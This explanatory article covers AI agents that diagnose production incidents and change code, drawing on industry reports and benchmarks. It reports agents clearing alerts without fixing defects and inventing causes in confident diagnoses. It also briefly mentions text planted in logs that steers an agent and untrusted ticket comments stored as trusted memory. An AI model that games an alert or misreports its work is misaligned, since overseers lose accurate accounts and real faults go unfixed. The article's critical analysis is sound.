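# AI agents that find the causes of engineering failures and change the code: access control, data classification and accountability

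## What a root-cause agent does, from alert to code change

A root-cause agent is an AI agent that investigates a failure in a technical system, identifies its cause, and proposes or makes a change to remove that cause. "AI agent" here means a large language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a query or a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes a conclusion. Most root-cause agents work at companies that run large online services, where they take over much of the engineers' on-call work.

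### The job before the agent

An online service runs as many separate programs on many machines, and its engineers know what those programs are doing mainly through the records the programs produce, called *telemetry*. A log is a time-stamped line of text about a single event, such as a failed connection to a database. A metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as the share of requests that end in an error. A trace records the path of one request through every program that handled it.

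An *alert* (or alarm) is a rule about telemetry. For example, if more than 1% of requests fail for five minutes, monitoring software sends a message to the engineer on call, who has agreed to answer at any hour. That engineer may have a *runbook* for this kind of alert (Google calls it a playbook), which lists the graphs to open, the causes to rule out and the commands to run. Findings go into a *bug tracker* such as Jira, a shared list of tickets with one ticket per problem. A ticket may begin with an alert or a customer's complaint.

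If the fault is in the code, the engineer looks in the *repository*, which holds the code and a history of who changed what and when. Engineers usually edit a separate copy, called a branch, rather than the running version. They then open a *pull request*, a proposed change that has to pass automatic checks and a colleague's review before anyone merges it into the main version. *Deployment* then puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers.

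"Root cause" here means the fault whose removal would have prevented the failure, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. Suppose a program leaks memory slowly, and on the busiest day of the year it runs out and crashes. The error page that customers see is the symptom, the rush of traffic is the trigger, and the leak is the root cause. Restarting the program is a *mitigation*, which stops the harm for now but doesn't fix the leak.

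Companies automated the easy parts of this work long ago. The rest is hard to script because one symptom can have many causes. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an account of a root-cause agent at Meta, describes a family of incidents that all began when a service that runs machine-learning models started to reject requests and its processes kept dying. The cause could be a failure in an upstream service, test traffic, a software or settings change, or requests in an incompatible form, and each possibility called for different evidence and a different remedy. A script can only follow a path that somebody foresaw, while an agent can choose its next query after seeing the last result.

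### One run, step by step

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) follows a single run from alarm to diagnosis. It comes from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team runs the servers that pass users' requests to language models from several companies, and it uses Kiro to investigate when they fail.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, responses from one model were stalling partway through. An alarm fired and monitoring software opened a ticket. A program called a dispatcher watches the ticket queue and starts a new agent session for every ticket, so nobody had to ask for an investigation. Meta's Diviner also has its own alerts, which fire before a problem is big enough to call in people and give the agent roughly half an hour's head start.

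Next the agent gathers evidence. A Kiro session starts with a file of standing rules and an index of 107 playbooks, each for one situation, and the agent opens only the playbook that matches the ticket. Somarouthu's team learned not to load everything at once, because by about the tenth runbook the model's input fills up with instructions for alarms that have not fired. The agent then queries logs, cloud accounts, tickets and deployment records through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The agent only reads in 96.9% of its tool calls. Agents elsewhere also read code. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes one that writes its own database queries against production metrics and reads Jira's source code and its recent changes.

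Evidence is useful only for testing a possible cause. A drop in availability at Kiro might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The standing rules require the agent to test and rule out competing hypotheses before stating a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule has helped more than any model upgrade. A week earlier, an alarm on another new model looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent used request records to trace where each failed request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two "cells", isolated groups of servers that each handle part of the traffic. A general shortage would not concentrate errors in two cells. The remaining hypothesis, uneven quotas between cells, led to a hidden bug in a system the service depends on.

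Ghosh and colleagues describe how Meta's Diviner uses software around the model to keep a list of hypotheses, mark each one as supported, refuted or unresolved, and link it to the observations behind the mark. A query that times out counts as no evidence, because an agent that reads "query failed" as "no errors found" can rule out the true cause. An empty result counts against a hypothesis only if the query covered the right place and time and had the right permissions. If a software change came just before a failure, that timing is evidence that the change caused it, but not proof. If undoing the change does not restore service, something else was probably involved too.

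Kiro's diagnosis reached the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, a time that does not include the repair. According to the post, streams were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. The agent had ruled out the other explanations, recommended a next step and linked its claims to the queries behind them. The on-call engineer read the brief and replied in one sentence, with a choice between filing an escalation and having the bug addressed. The agent had not quite found a root cause in the strict sense, since it had narrowed the possibilities to two and left the decision to a person. Atlassian builds this kind of uncertainty into its output, which InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes as a ranked set of hypotheses about where a failure starts and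 how it spreads.

The Kiro team has only begun to let its agent turn diagnoses into code changes. The agent now drafts some fixes, and a person must review each one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a worked example of the whole process. One agent investigates the alarm and writes a mitigation plan. A few small programs then pass the plan to a second agent, the command-line version of Kiro, which runs unattended on a build server. A script creates a branch with the investigation's identifiers in its name, the second agent edits the files there, and automatic checks examine the result. If the edits pass, the script opens a pull request with the investigating agent's reasoning in the description.

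Some of the limits on those edits are written instructions to the model: change at most three files, add no new files or dependencies, delete nothing, and make no changes if the plan is ambiguous. The model can fail to follow these instructions. After the edit, ordinary code counts the changed files, checks whether any are protected and tests the syntax. It blocks any change that fails these checks.

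A developer then reviews the pull request. Approving and merging it deploys the fix. This review is the only manual step in AWS's design, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at the incident.

*Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes a chain of three agents with an extra check between the investigation and the code change. Salem is an engineer at LaunchDarkly, which uses the chain and sells tools for switching software features on and off. A triage agent investigates the alert and, if the problem looks real and the agent's confidence is at least medium, writes a repair plan into a Jira ticket. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and call in a person. An implementation agent carries out an approved plan, opens the pull request and asks the engineer on call to review it.

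Salem had more trouble with the handovers between agents than with their reasoning. In an early version, the triage agent was supposed to start the next agent by adding an emoji to a Slack message. This sometimes failed, and the chain stopped with no ticket and nothing to retry. Now the status of the Jira ticket triggers each step. The agents could also duplicate work. If the same error fired five times, they would write five plans and open five nearly identical pull requests. To prevent this, the automation computes a key from the stable parts of each failure and looks for an earlier ticket with the same key. It also keeps repairs that a person has declined separate from those nobody has looked at yet, because mixing them up would make the agents ignore the next alert about a problem that was still waiting for someone.

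### Advising, proposing and acting

These systems differ in how far the agent goes before a person steps in. Three modes cover the range.

- *Advise*: the agent produces text, such as a diagnosis with its evidence and perhaps a recommendation. A person carries out whatever follows.
- *Propose a change*: the agent prepares something ready to apply, such as a pull request or a restart, which has no effect until a person approves it.
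- *Act*: the agent changes the live system itself, and people hear about it at the time or afterwards.

Diviner only advises the engineers who respond to an incident, and they decide whether and how to mitigate it. The software around the model removes the known tools for changing anything. AWS's chain and LaunchDarkly's loop propose changes. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SRE Agent choose whether the agent proposes actions or takes them (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). In the example from Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent in "review" mode finds that an application is slow because it lacks memory. It proposes a restart, with a warning about 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and buttons to approve or deny. In "autonomous" mode, the agent restarts the application and reports that it did.

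Google uses a finer scale. *AI in SRE*, a May 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent manages a whole incident, including kinds that no simple playbook covers. L1 corresponds to advising and L2 to proposing. From L3 upwards the agent acts alone, though at L3 only in well-defined situations. Google's agent, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. It needs a person's approval for critical operations, but it mitigates minor incidents by itself, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter piece about the same programme, also titled *AI in SRE*, add that Google sees no need to replace conventional automation with an agent where the automation already does the job.

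AI Operator shows that a mode applies to an action, not to a whole product. Within a single week, Kiro's engineers told their agent to stop asking permission to draft a code change, since the review is the approval, and never to close a ticket or change its severity, since only people do that. Microsoft's review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so an agent that must ask before a restart can still send an email without asking. In a repository where software merges and deploys whatever passes the tests, opening a pull request is an action rather than a proposal, because no person has to approve it.

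### How widely companies use them

Surveys suggest the practice is already common. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, and that 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. In Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT leaders, 52% were comfortable letting AI fully remediate incidents on its own. That figure does not show how many already do so, and Meta, the Kiro team and LaunchDarkly all keep a person between the agent's conclusion and the live system.

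The companies' own figures give some sense of scale but measure different things. Meta reports several thousand alert-triggered investigations a month. Google reports thousands of incidents in total for AI Operator. The Kiro team's agent completes about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Its monthly bill equals the price of nine top-tier Kiro subscriptions.

*From Bug Report to Pull Request* (Milev, Kanagala and Cholette, 2026) describes Sherlock, an agent used at Navan, a business-travel company. Sherlock starts from a Jira ticket with an error description or a screenshot, finds the error in New Relic, a monitoring product, traces it to the responsible code, and opens a pull request on GitHub. It resolved 41% of 100 production tickets, where "resolved" means that it created a pull request, whether or not anyone merged it or the error went away. This took about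 9 minutes on average, against 4.2 hours by hand, but the comparison may not be fair because the tickets an agent can finish are likely to be the easier ones. Even with these limitations, Sherlock saved engineers a lot of work drafting fixes.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports the largest volume of alerts. In May 2026, its *Introducing Auto-Triage* announced a feature that starts work on bug reports as they arrive, then posts a summary, tags the right person or opens a pull request. Devin Oncall followed in October. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, report that it handles thousands of production alerts every day across Cognition's customers, and that it handled half of all incidents from start to finish at one customer, the investment platform AngelList. Cognition chose these success stories itself, and "handled" is a vague term.

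One of those customers is RV Tech, the joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, which uses Devin to investigate vehicle problems that customers report. The agent extracts the vehicle's identifier and the time from a report, fetches the logs, runs scripts to parse them and makes a first assessment. Engineers review that assessment instead of doing the first pass by hand, which has let one team move several engineers back to product work.

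Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment, has tried using agents to investigate failures in its nightly tests. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a coordinated group of agents on two real failures. They measured 120 runs and asked six practitioners to judge the reports. The single agent was faster and cheaper, but two failures are too few to settle which design is better in general. The work was recognisably the same as at Meta or Kiro, except that it started from a test result instead of an alarm.

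In each of these settings the agent needs access to the company's systems, often including the ability to change them. This raises three questions. The first is what the agent may read and change, since an agent that can search every log, ticket and repository can see more than most of the engineers it works for. The second is which inputs the company may show the agent, and which of those the agent should trust. A driver's report, for example, contains a vehicle's identifier and is also text from outside the company. At Kiro, a faulty pipeline once stored raw ticket comments as if they were engineers' corrections, and later sessions treated them as operational wisdom. The third is who is accountable for the result. At LaunchDarkly, a real employee had to authorise the agents' connection to GitHub, so the agents' pull requests appear under that employee's name.

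## What counts as a correct diagnosis

Engineers use "cause" loosely. "The deploy did it" can mean that the new release contained a bug, that it triggered an old one, or only that it went out just before the failure began. Each case needs a different repair, so judging an agent's diagnosis requires a stricter test.

### The counterfactual test

The root cause of a failure is the fault whose removal would have prevented it. An investigator can check whether something is the root cause by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it, with everything else unchanged.

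That question alone admits too many causes. The leaking program would not have crashed without the leak, but it also would not have crashed without the rush of customers, or without electricity. The word "fault" limits the answer to defects, which include the leak but not the rush of customers. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) follows an older convention from research on dependable systems, in which a fault is a defect such as a bug, a broken disk or a wrong setting. A fault can cause an error, which is abnormal behaviour inside the system, and an error that reaches users is a failure.

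One of the failures that Clark and colleagues stage on a test system helps distinguish the other terms. In a hotel-booking application, each internal request times out after only 50 milliseconds and is retried up to 30 times. The application is handling 3,000 requests per second when its processors briefly slow down. Requests time out and are retried all at once, and the retries keep the application overloaded even after the processors return to normal speed.

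| Term | Meaning | In the hotel-booking failure |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What users or monitoring software see | Requests time out |
| Trigger | The event that starts the failure when it starts | The brief processor slowdown |
| Contributing condition | Something that makes the failure possible or worse without being a defect | The heavy load |
| Root cause | The defect whose removal would have prevented the failure | The short timeout combined with 30 retries |
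| Mere correlate | Something that happens at the same time and makes no difference | An unrelated program restarting in the same minute |

A change that would have prevented a failure may not end it once it has started. By the time anyone investigates, the slowdown is over but the failure continues. Correcting the retry setting may not end it either, because the backlog of retries can remain until someone restarts the services.

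Some failures occur only when two defects are present together. Clark and colleagues build other failures from a bad application setting and a processor or memory limit that is too low, and a correct diagnosis has to name both and explain how they interact. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, goes further in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* and rejects the idea of a single root cause. Palcuie says the rollout or the code change is never the only cause of an outage, because the company's processes also let it happen.

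It is fair to object that a failure may have no single root cause, but the test still works. An investigator can always ask a further question, such as why the timeout was so short or why no reviewer noticed. Where to stop depends on who needs the answer. An agent that will change the code needs to find a defect that a code change can remove, while a manager may need to know why nobody tests timeout settings.

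### A release in the same minute

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and traces, built a small online shop in which the timing of events suggests the wrong cause. A checkout service calls a pricing service, which calls an exchange-rate service. At 09:55:33 the exchange-rate service starts rejecting about a third of its requests because its stored rates are older than the 15 minutes it allows. The failures spread to pricing and then to checkout, where customers see errors. In the same minute, a new release of the checkout service goes live. A product-search service, which plays no part in checkout, also starts timing out, and its error rate of 36.4% is the highest of any service.

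Elastic gave the incident to its default agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mentioned the release. The agent correctly traced the errors to the exchange-rate service and set the search problem aside. But it also tried to connect the release to the stale rates, and in three runs it invented three different mechanisms: a restart that lost the stored rates, a new code path, and code that no longer tolerated old data.

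If the new release contained the fault, it should have failed more often than the old version. The two ran side by side, with about 3,700 requests each, and the new version failed 27.2% of the time against 28.2% for the old. Traces similarly suggest that the search service did not cause the checkout errors. Elastic found 2,043 traces with errors from all three checkout services and 1,324 with errors from search alone, but none with both checkout and search errors.

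Comparing the two versions can miss a fault that the release caused, because a release can damage something both versions depend on, and then both fail alike. In this case the rates were already 1,127 seconds old at the first error, so the feed had stopped updating almost 19 minutes earlier, before the release, and the release did not stop it. The comparison is also impossible when a release replaces every copy of the old version at once.

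Elastic then built an agent with queries for these checks and a rule to dismiss a possible cause only when an observation contradicts it. The agent ruled out the release and the search service as causes in 72 seconds. It listed why the feed had stopped as an open question, because no log recorded the reason. By the counterfactual test, it had not found the root cause. The stale rates were a symptom of whatever stopped the feed, so an agent that told an engineer to start with the "stale rates bug" would have sent that engineer to the wrong program.

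### A crash that a null check silences

Suppose a program for printing shipping labels crashes whenever an order arrives without an address. An agent reads the crash report, finds the line that uses the missing value, and adds a *null check*, which tests that a value exists before the program uses it. The program now skips any order without an address, so the crashes stop and the alert clears. These orders keep arriving, but they don't ship and no one is notified.

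Whether "missing null check" is a correct diagnosis depends on which failure it is supposed to explain. It passes the counterfactual test for the crash but not for the customers' undelivered parcels, because orders without addresses would not have shipped even with the check in place. The fault behind the undelivered parcels is whatever loses the addresses, perhaps a web form that stopped saving them.

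A null check can also be the whole repair. If some customers collect their goods in person, an order without an address is valid and the program should not have required one. The crash report looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the agent has to find out what the data is supposed to contain and where it came from.

Palcuie describes a real incident with this structure. On New Year's Eve, errors rose on one of Anthropic's models, and Claude traced them to image-processing code that failed on requests with exactly 22 images. Claude then checked who was sending these requests, found about 200 accounts that had all started that night, out of roughly 4,000 created in the same way, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie admits that a human responder working alone would have reported a bug and not called the account-abuse team. A patch for the bug would have ended the errors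 and presumably let the fraudulent requests through.

### Scoring a diagnosis against a known fault

Marking a diagnosis right or wrong requires knowing what caused the failure, and the surest way to know is to cause it deliberately. SREGym does this on live systems. Each of its 90 problems starts a working application under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, and then injects one or more faults. These range from a wrong network port or a missing setting to failing disks and errors in the operating system. SREGym can also inject *noise*, meaning small disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as dropped packets or an unrelated program restarting. In the noisy runs, two disturbances start every five minutes and last two minutes each.

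The agent submits a diagnosis in plain language and then tries to repair the system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, in three groups of three. The first group covers whether the agent named the component where the fault began, rather than one that failed as a result. The second covers whether it identified the mechanism and the concrete details, such as the wrong port number. The third covers whether it got the extent of the damage right without blaming healthy components. The score is the number of yes answers divided by nine, and the pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis that fails a whole group cannot pass. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses.

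The pass mark allows a diagnosis to miss two questions. One that names the right service but not the mechanism or the wrong value can therefore pass, provided it makes no false claim about the kind of fault. That may be enough for an engineer who knows where to look next, but it is not enough to write a correct patch.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses a harsher rule. Agents investigate saved snapshots of 59 incidents and list the components responsible. If the list leaves out a true cause, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the share of the list that is correct, so naming the true cause and one wrong component scores 50%. The benchmark's designers decided where the chain of causes stops, so an agent loses marks for naming the tool used to inject the fault, even though removing that tool would certainly have prevented the failure.

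### Why a restored service is weak evidence

SREGym scores the repair separately from the diagnosis, so its results show how often one succeeds without the other. Clark and colleagues found that when the first diagnosis was wrong, agents still restored the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. Stratus, a research agent built for this work, restored the system in 78.5% of runs when using Sonnet 4.6 without noise, but only 54.8% of runs had both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair. About three in ten of its recoveries therefore followed a wrong diagnosis.

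Some runs fixed the failure even though the written diagnosis was wrong, for two reasons. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that often works, without knowing why it worked. In other runs it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else, but the written diagnosis still gave its first idea. A company that keeps only the first diagnosis and the final status would record both kinds of run as successful investigations.

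Restarting a program is the crudest way to clear an alert without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems this way in ITBench, the IBM benchmark behind ITBench-AA. A recovery after rolling back a release is also weak evidence that the release caused the failure, because a rollback usually restarts the program too, and the restart may have produced the recovery.

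A failed repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. Even with a correct diagnosis, agents restored the system in only 68% to 89% of runs, so an engineer who rejects a diagnosis because the first repair didn't work may be rejecting a correct one.

### From 61% to 100%

Clark and colleagues published SREGym in May 2026 with results for Stratus and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and each pairing of agent and model attempted every problem three times. The pairings' rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%. Without noise, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and successfully repaired the problem in 60.7% of runs, the highest combined rate. Noise lowered every pairing's diagnosis score, and Claude Code's fell from 72.6% to 62.6%.

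The kind of failure mattered more than the choice of agent. Clark and colleagues put the difference in combined results at up to 40%. Codex succeeded in 57.8% of runs on 34 problems taken from older benchmarks, mostly single faults in applications. Its success rate fell to 15.4% on 13 problems of kinds new to SREGym, including hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the new set is small and Claude Code oddly did better on it with noise (48.7%) than without (28.2%).

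When a disk returned intermittent read errors, none of the nine runs without noise identified the mechanism. The agents attributed the failure to poor error handling in the application, and in the Stratus and Claude Code runs they never proposed checking the disk. In the failures with two interacting causes, the agents usually found the bad application setting, which shows up in traces, but almost never found the resource limit, which produces no error message.

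Clark and colleagues also report that all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the answer. In one problem, a shop's front end lacked a setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the front end in any run. Stratus stopped searching after it noticed a low memory limit elsewhere. In another problem, someone had changed a database password, and one agent blamed memory even though it had mentioned the password command several times.

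Newer models have beaten these scores on SREGym-Lite, an easier subset of the benchmark with 17 faults. Rachleff and colleagues at Cognition collected the best published result for each model as of October 15, 2026.

| Model | Agent | Diagnosed and repaired | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% | Public leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% | Public leaderboard |
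| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% | Cognition's own test |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% | Cognition's own test |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% | Cognition's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% | Cognition's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | CloudThinker | 100% | Public leaderboard |

These models all became available in Devin between July and October, so progress was fast. The table can't separate the models' contribution from that of the agents around them, since both change from row to row. But two competing agents reached 100% with the same model, which suggests that much of the progress came from the models.

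An agent that fails on one comparable fault in ten would still get all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite right about one time in six, so a perfect score does not show that an agent is nearly always right. The Lite results also don't cover the full set of 90, where the older agents had most trouble with hardware faults and interacting causes. On ITBench-AA, Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47% and GPT-5.5 followed with 46%, but that ranking predates the models that got perfect scores on SREGym-Lite. ITBench-AA's most useful result may be that longer investigations were not more accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%, partly because models that investigated for longer also listed components that had not caused the failure.

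### Thin evidence and invented causes

In a contained test there is always a fault, and the agent can usually reach the evidence for it, but neither is guaranteed in production. The exchange-rate feed in Elastic's shop stopped without leaving a log entry, and in a large company the key evidence may be in another team's system.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models diagnose incidents from limited evidence. The researchers collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that revealed the cause. Eight models then had to predict the cause from the title and a short summary, with no logs or tools. People checked 375 predictions from three of the models. They judged 26.4% correct, and only seven predictions matched the real cause precisely.

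That is a poor score, but the task was often impossible. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers, and nothing in the summary pointed to it. The sensible answer would have been that the summary was insufficient. The models gave that kind of answer in only 16 of the 375 predictions, and in 84 they gave a wrong cause that contained invented facts.

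CloudIR-Bench also shows how a bad scoring method can hide this. Evaluators often score free text by its similarity to a reference answer, either by counting shared words or by using a language model to compare meanings. For the file-attachment incident, a model blamed the upload function and guessed at a problem with a "backend service, API, or database". This answer was wrong but scored highly. Tran and colleagues explain that diagnoses usually take the form "A due to B", where A is the visible problem and B is the cause. A model can copy A from the summary, get B wrong and still share most of its words with the reference. Anyone choosing a product by its "similarity to expert diagnoses" should therefore ask how the vendor measured similarity.

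The three models that people checked were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The newest of the eight was GPT-5.2, and all are well behind the GPT-6 models. The 26.4% is therefore weak evidence about current agents, which can also query logs, but the scoring problem does not depend on the model.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) examined the reasoning of six open models, from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 300 recorded faults from two test applications. One design gave the model all the alerts and a map of the system and asked for an answer in a single pass. Another, ReAct, let the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, as most root-cause agents do. A third had it write a plan and then carry it out. The experiment took 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time.

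A model could offer three hypotheses, and a hypothesis counted as correct if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. The best accuracy was only 36% on the simpler application and 9% on the harder one, against 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Tools and plans seldom improved accuracy, and they reduced it for the smallest models. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had the right component among its three hypotheses in 31% of single-pass runs, 23% of ReAct runs and 5% of planned runs. Withholding traces tended to improve the results, because models given traces focused on the calls between services and missed other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

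Riddell and colleagues then sorted the reasoning errors into 16 types and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Four types were associated with clearly lower accuracy: fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence had contradicted it. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and a hard incident can cause both reasoning errors and a wrong answer, so preventing the errors might improve accuracy less than the figure suggests.

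The study's stated limits are that every incident had a single fault and that it tested no proprietary models. Its accuracy figures are out of date, since even the models in the original SREGym tests were much stronger. But Clark and colleagues saw the same fixation on an early hypothesis in Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Rachleff and colleagues report 100% on SREGym-Lite but say in the same post that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper.

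### Correlation on call, and a second agent as a check

Palcuie's March 2026 talk at QCon London, a software conference, was a mixed report from someone with good reason to want the agent to succeed. Palcuie calls language models superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

The main example is an outage that Anthropic has had many times. The servers that run Claude use a store called the KV cache to keep intermediate results for text they have already processed. When the cache breaks, the servers have to process many prompts again. On a graph, requests roughly double when the errors begin, and both fall together. Claude's explanation of the graph each time was that traffic had grown and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says a written note about the cache fixes this one case, but the model will still make the same mistake in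 the other 99.

As in the retry storm, a consequence of the fault was mistaken for its cause. Extra servers might have reduced the errors by handling some of the repeated work, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer on the team that runs automatic tests of new code recounts that about 44 tests had stopped running on a new service. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, which is a switch for part of the software. The clue was again timing, but a flag is unusually easy to test because an engineer can turn it off and see whether the tests come back. Engineers can't test a theory about a broken cache this way in the middle of an outage.

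Rachleff and colleagues describe how Cognition uses a second agent to guard against premature conclusions. This reviewer runs alongside the investigating agent and reads its recent reasoning, tool calls and results. It checks whether the first agent has treated correlation as causation, dismissed telemetry that contradicts its current theory, or confused a trigger with the underlying problem. If the first agent blames a recent deployment because of its timing, the reviewer should challenge it to find a mechanism. The first agent still decides how to investigate. LaunchDarkly's validator does a related job later, once there is a repair plan.

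Adding a reviewer is sensible because the software, rather than the engineer, then tells the first agent to "dig deeper". It is harder to say how much the reviewer helps, because the 100% score is for Devin Oncall as a whole. A reviewer that works from the first agent's record can also see only what that agent looked up. In the SREGym case where no run inspected the front end, a reviewer could have flagged the search as too narrow, but it could not have found the missing setting in the record. If both agents use the same model, they may also accept the same wrong explanation.

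Elastic's approach is less general but easier to check. Its comparison of error rates between versions gives the same numbers whoever runs it, and a person can repeat it in a minute. Where such a query exists, it is better evidence than a second opinion. A reviewer agent is most useful for the many causes that nobody has written a query for.

### When the diagnosis becomes a code change

*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, warns that invented output can mislead the people responding to an incident if it isn't tied to evidence. As long as the agent only advises, the damage is mostly lost time, because an engineer who follows a wrong lead finds that it doesn't explain the failure and returns to the logs.

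There are fewer chances to notice a wrong diagnosis when an agent goes on to change the code. Clark and colleagues found that once an agent had written down a cause, it tended to read later evidence as support and stopped producing alternatives. In a chain like AWS's, the written diagnosis goes to a second agent that carries out the plan and has even less reason to doubt the diagnosis. The chain will also pass along a diagnosis that an outsider has steered by planting text in a log.

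The change can also remove the evidence of the fault. The null check in the label printer stopped the crashes, which were the only sign that addresses were going missing. Even a harmless wrong fix can mislead later investigations. The agent that blamed memory in SREGym went on to raise the memory limit. In a test system, that change disappears with the next run, but in a company's repository it becomes permanent, and the next agent to investigate the service will read the persuasive explanation attached to it. Palcuie has seen the same problem in incident reports drafted by Claude. They read well but jump to a single cause, and when they circulate without a careful human check, the company gradually loses track of what really happened.

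Code review catches some of this, but the reviewer sees a tidy change that matches its description, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that human review can't keep pace with the volume of machine-written code. Automatic tests help if they include one that reproduces the failure, fails on the old code and passes on the new. Such a test checks the counterfactual automatically, but only for the failure its author had in mind. A test that feeds the label printer an order without an address would fail before the null check was added and pass afterwards, but the parcels would still not go out. To catch that, someone has to keep counting the orders that arrive without an address, even after the crashes have stopped.

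## Access: what the agent may read and change, and on whose authority

To count the orders that arrive without an address, an agent has to read the order records, which also hold customers' names and purchases. A company could reasonably refuse this access, or it could grant it without noticing by running the agent under the login of an engineer who already has it. Without access, the agent can't find a cause that lies in those records, but it can also do less damage when it gets something wrong.

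*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* decides whether that requester may perform a given action on a given resource. An agent authenticates with a *credential*, often a token, a long string of characters that the receiving system accepts as proof of identity. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a program that finds one in a file can use it. Administrators usually group permissions, such as reading the payment service's logs, into a named *role* that they can assign to a person or a program.

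*Least privilege* is the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its present task needs. This differs from read-only access, though people often confuse the two. An agent investigating one database breaks the rule if it can read every database in the company. Write access is consistent with the rule when the agent's task is to edit a single branch and it can write to only that branch. *Delegated authority* is permission that the agent borrows from a person, rather than permission that an administrator gives to the agent's own identity.

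The word "authorised" causes confusion in discussions of incidents because it has two meanings. In access control, a request is authorised if the rules permit it. An engineer who asks "did anyone authorise this?" usually wants to know whether a person agreed to it, and the rules may permit a request that nobody agreed to.

### Borrowed logins and separate identities

The quickest way to start using a root-cause agent is to run it under an engineer's existing login. Nobody has to design new permissions, and the agent can immediately reach the systems the engineer uses. Giving the agent its own identity takes more work.

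| | The agent uses an engineer's credentials | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Everything the engineer can, including systems unrelated to the incident | Whatever administrators have attached to its role |
| How the company revokes access | It cancels the engineer's credentials, so the engineer loses access too | It disables the agent's identity and leaves everyone else's alone |
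| What the audit log shows | The engineer's name, whoever acted | The agent's name, but not necessarily who or what started it |
| When the engineer leaves | The agent stops working, or a former employee's account stays open | Nothing changes |
| When someone with less access asks for help | The agent can use the engineer's permissions for that person | The agent can use its own permissions for that person |

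Pull requests from LaunchDarkly's chain of agents appear under the name of the employee who authorised the connection to GitHub, so somebody who reads only GitHub's history can't tell the employee's changes from the agents'.

In a third arrangement, the access token identifies both a person and the software acting on that person's behalf. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, allows this. The receiving system can then require both to have the necessary permission, and can log both. This arrangement needs a person to delegate authority to the agent. An agent that starts from an alarm, as Kiro's does, has no such person and needs some permissions of its own.

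### The confused deputy

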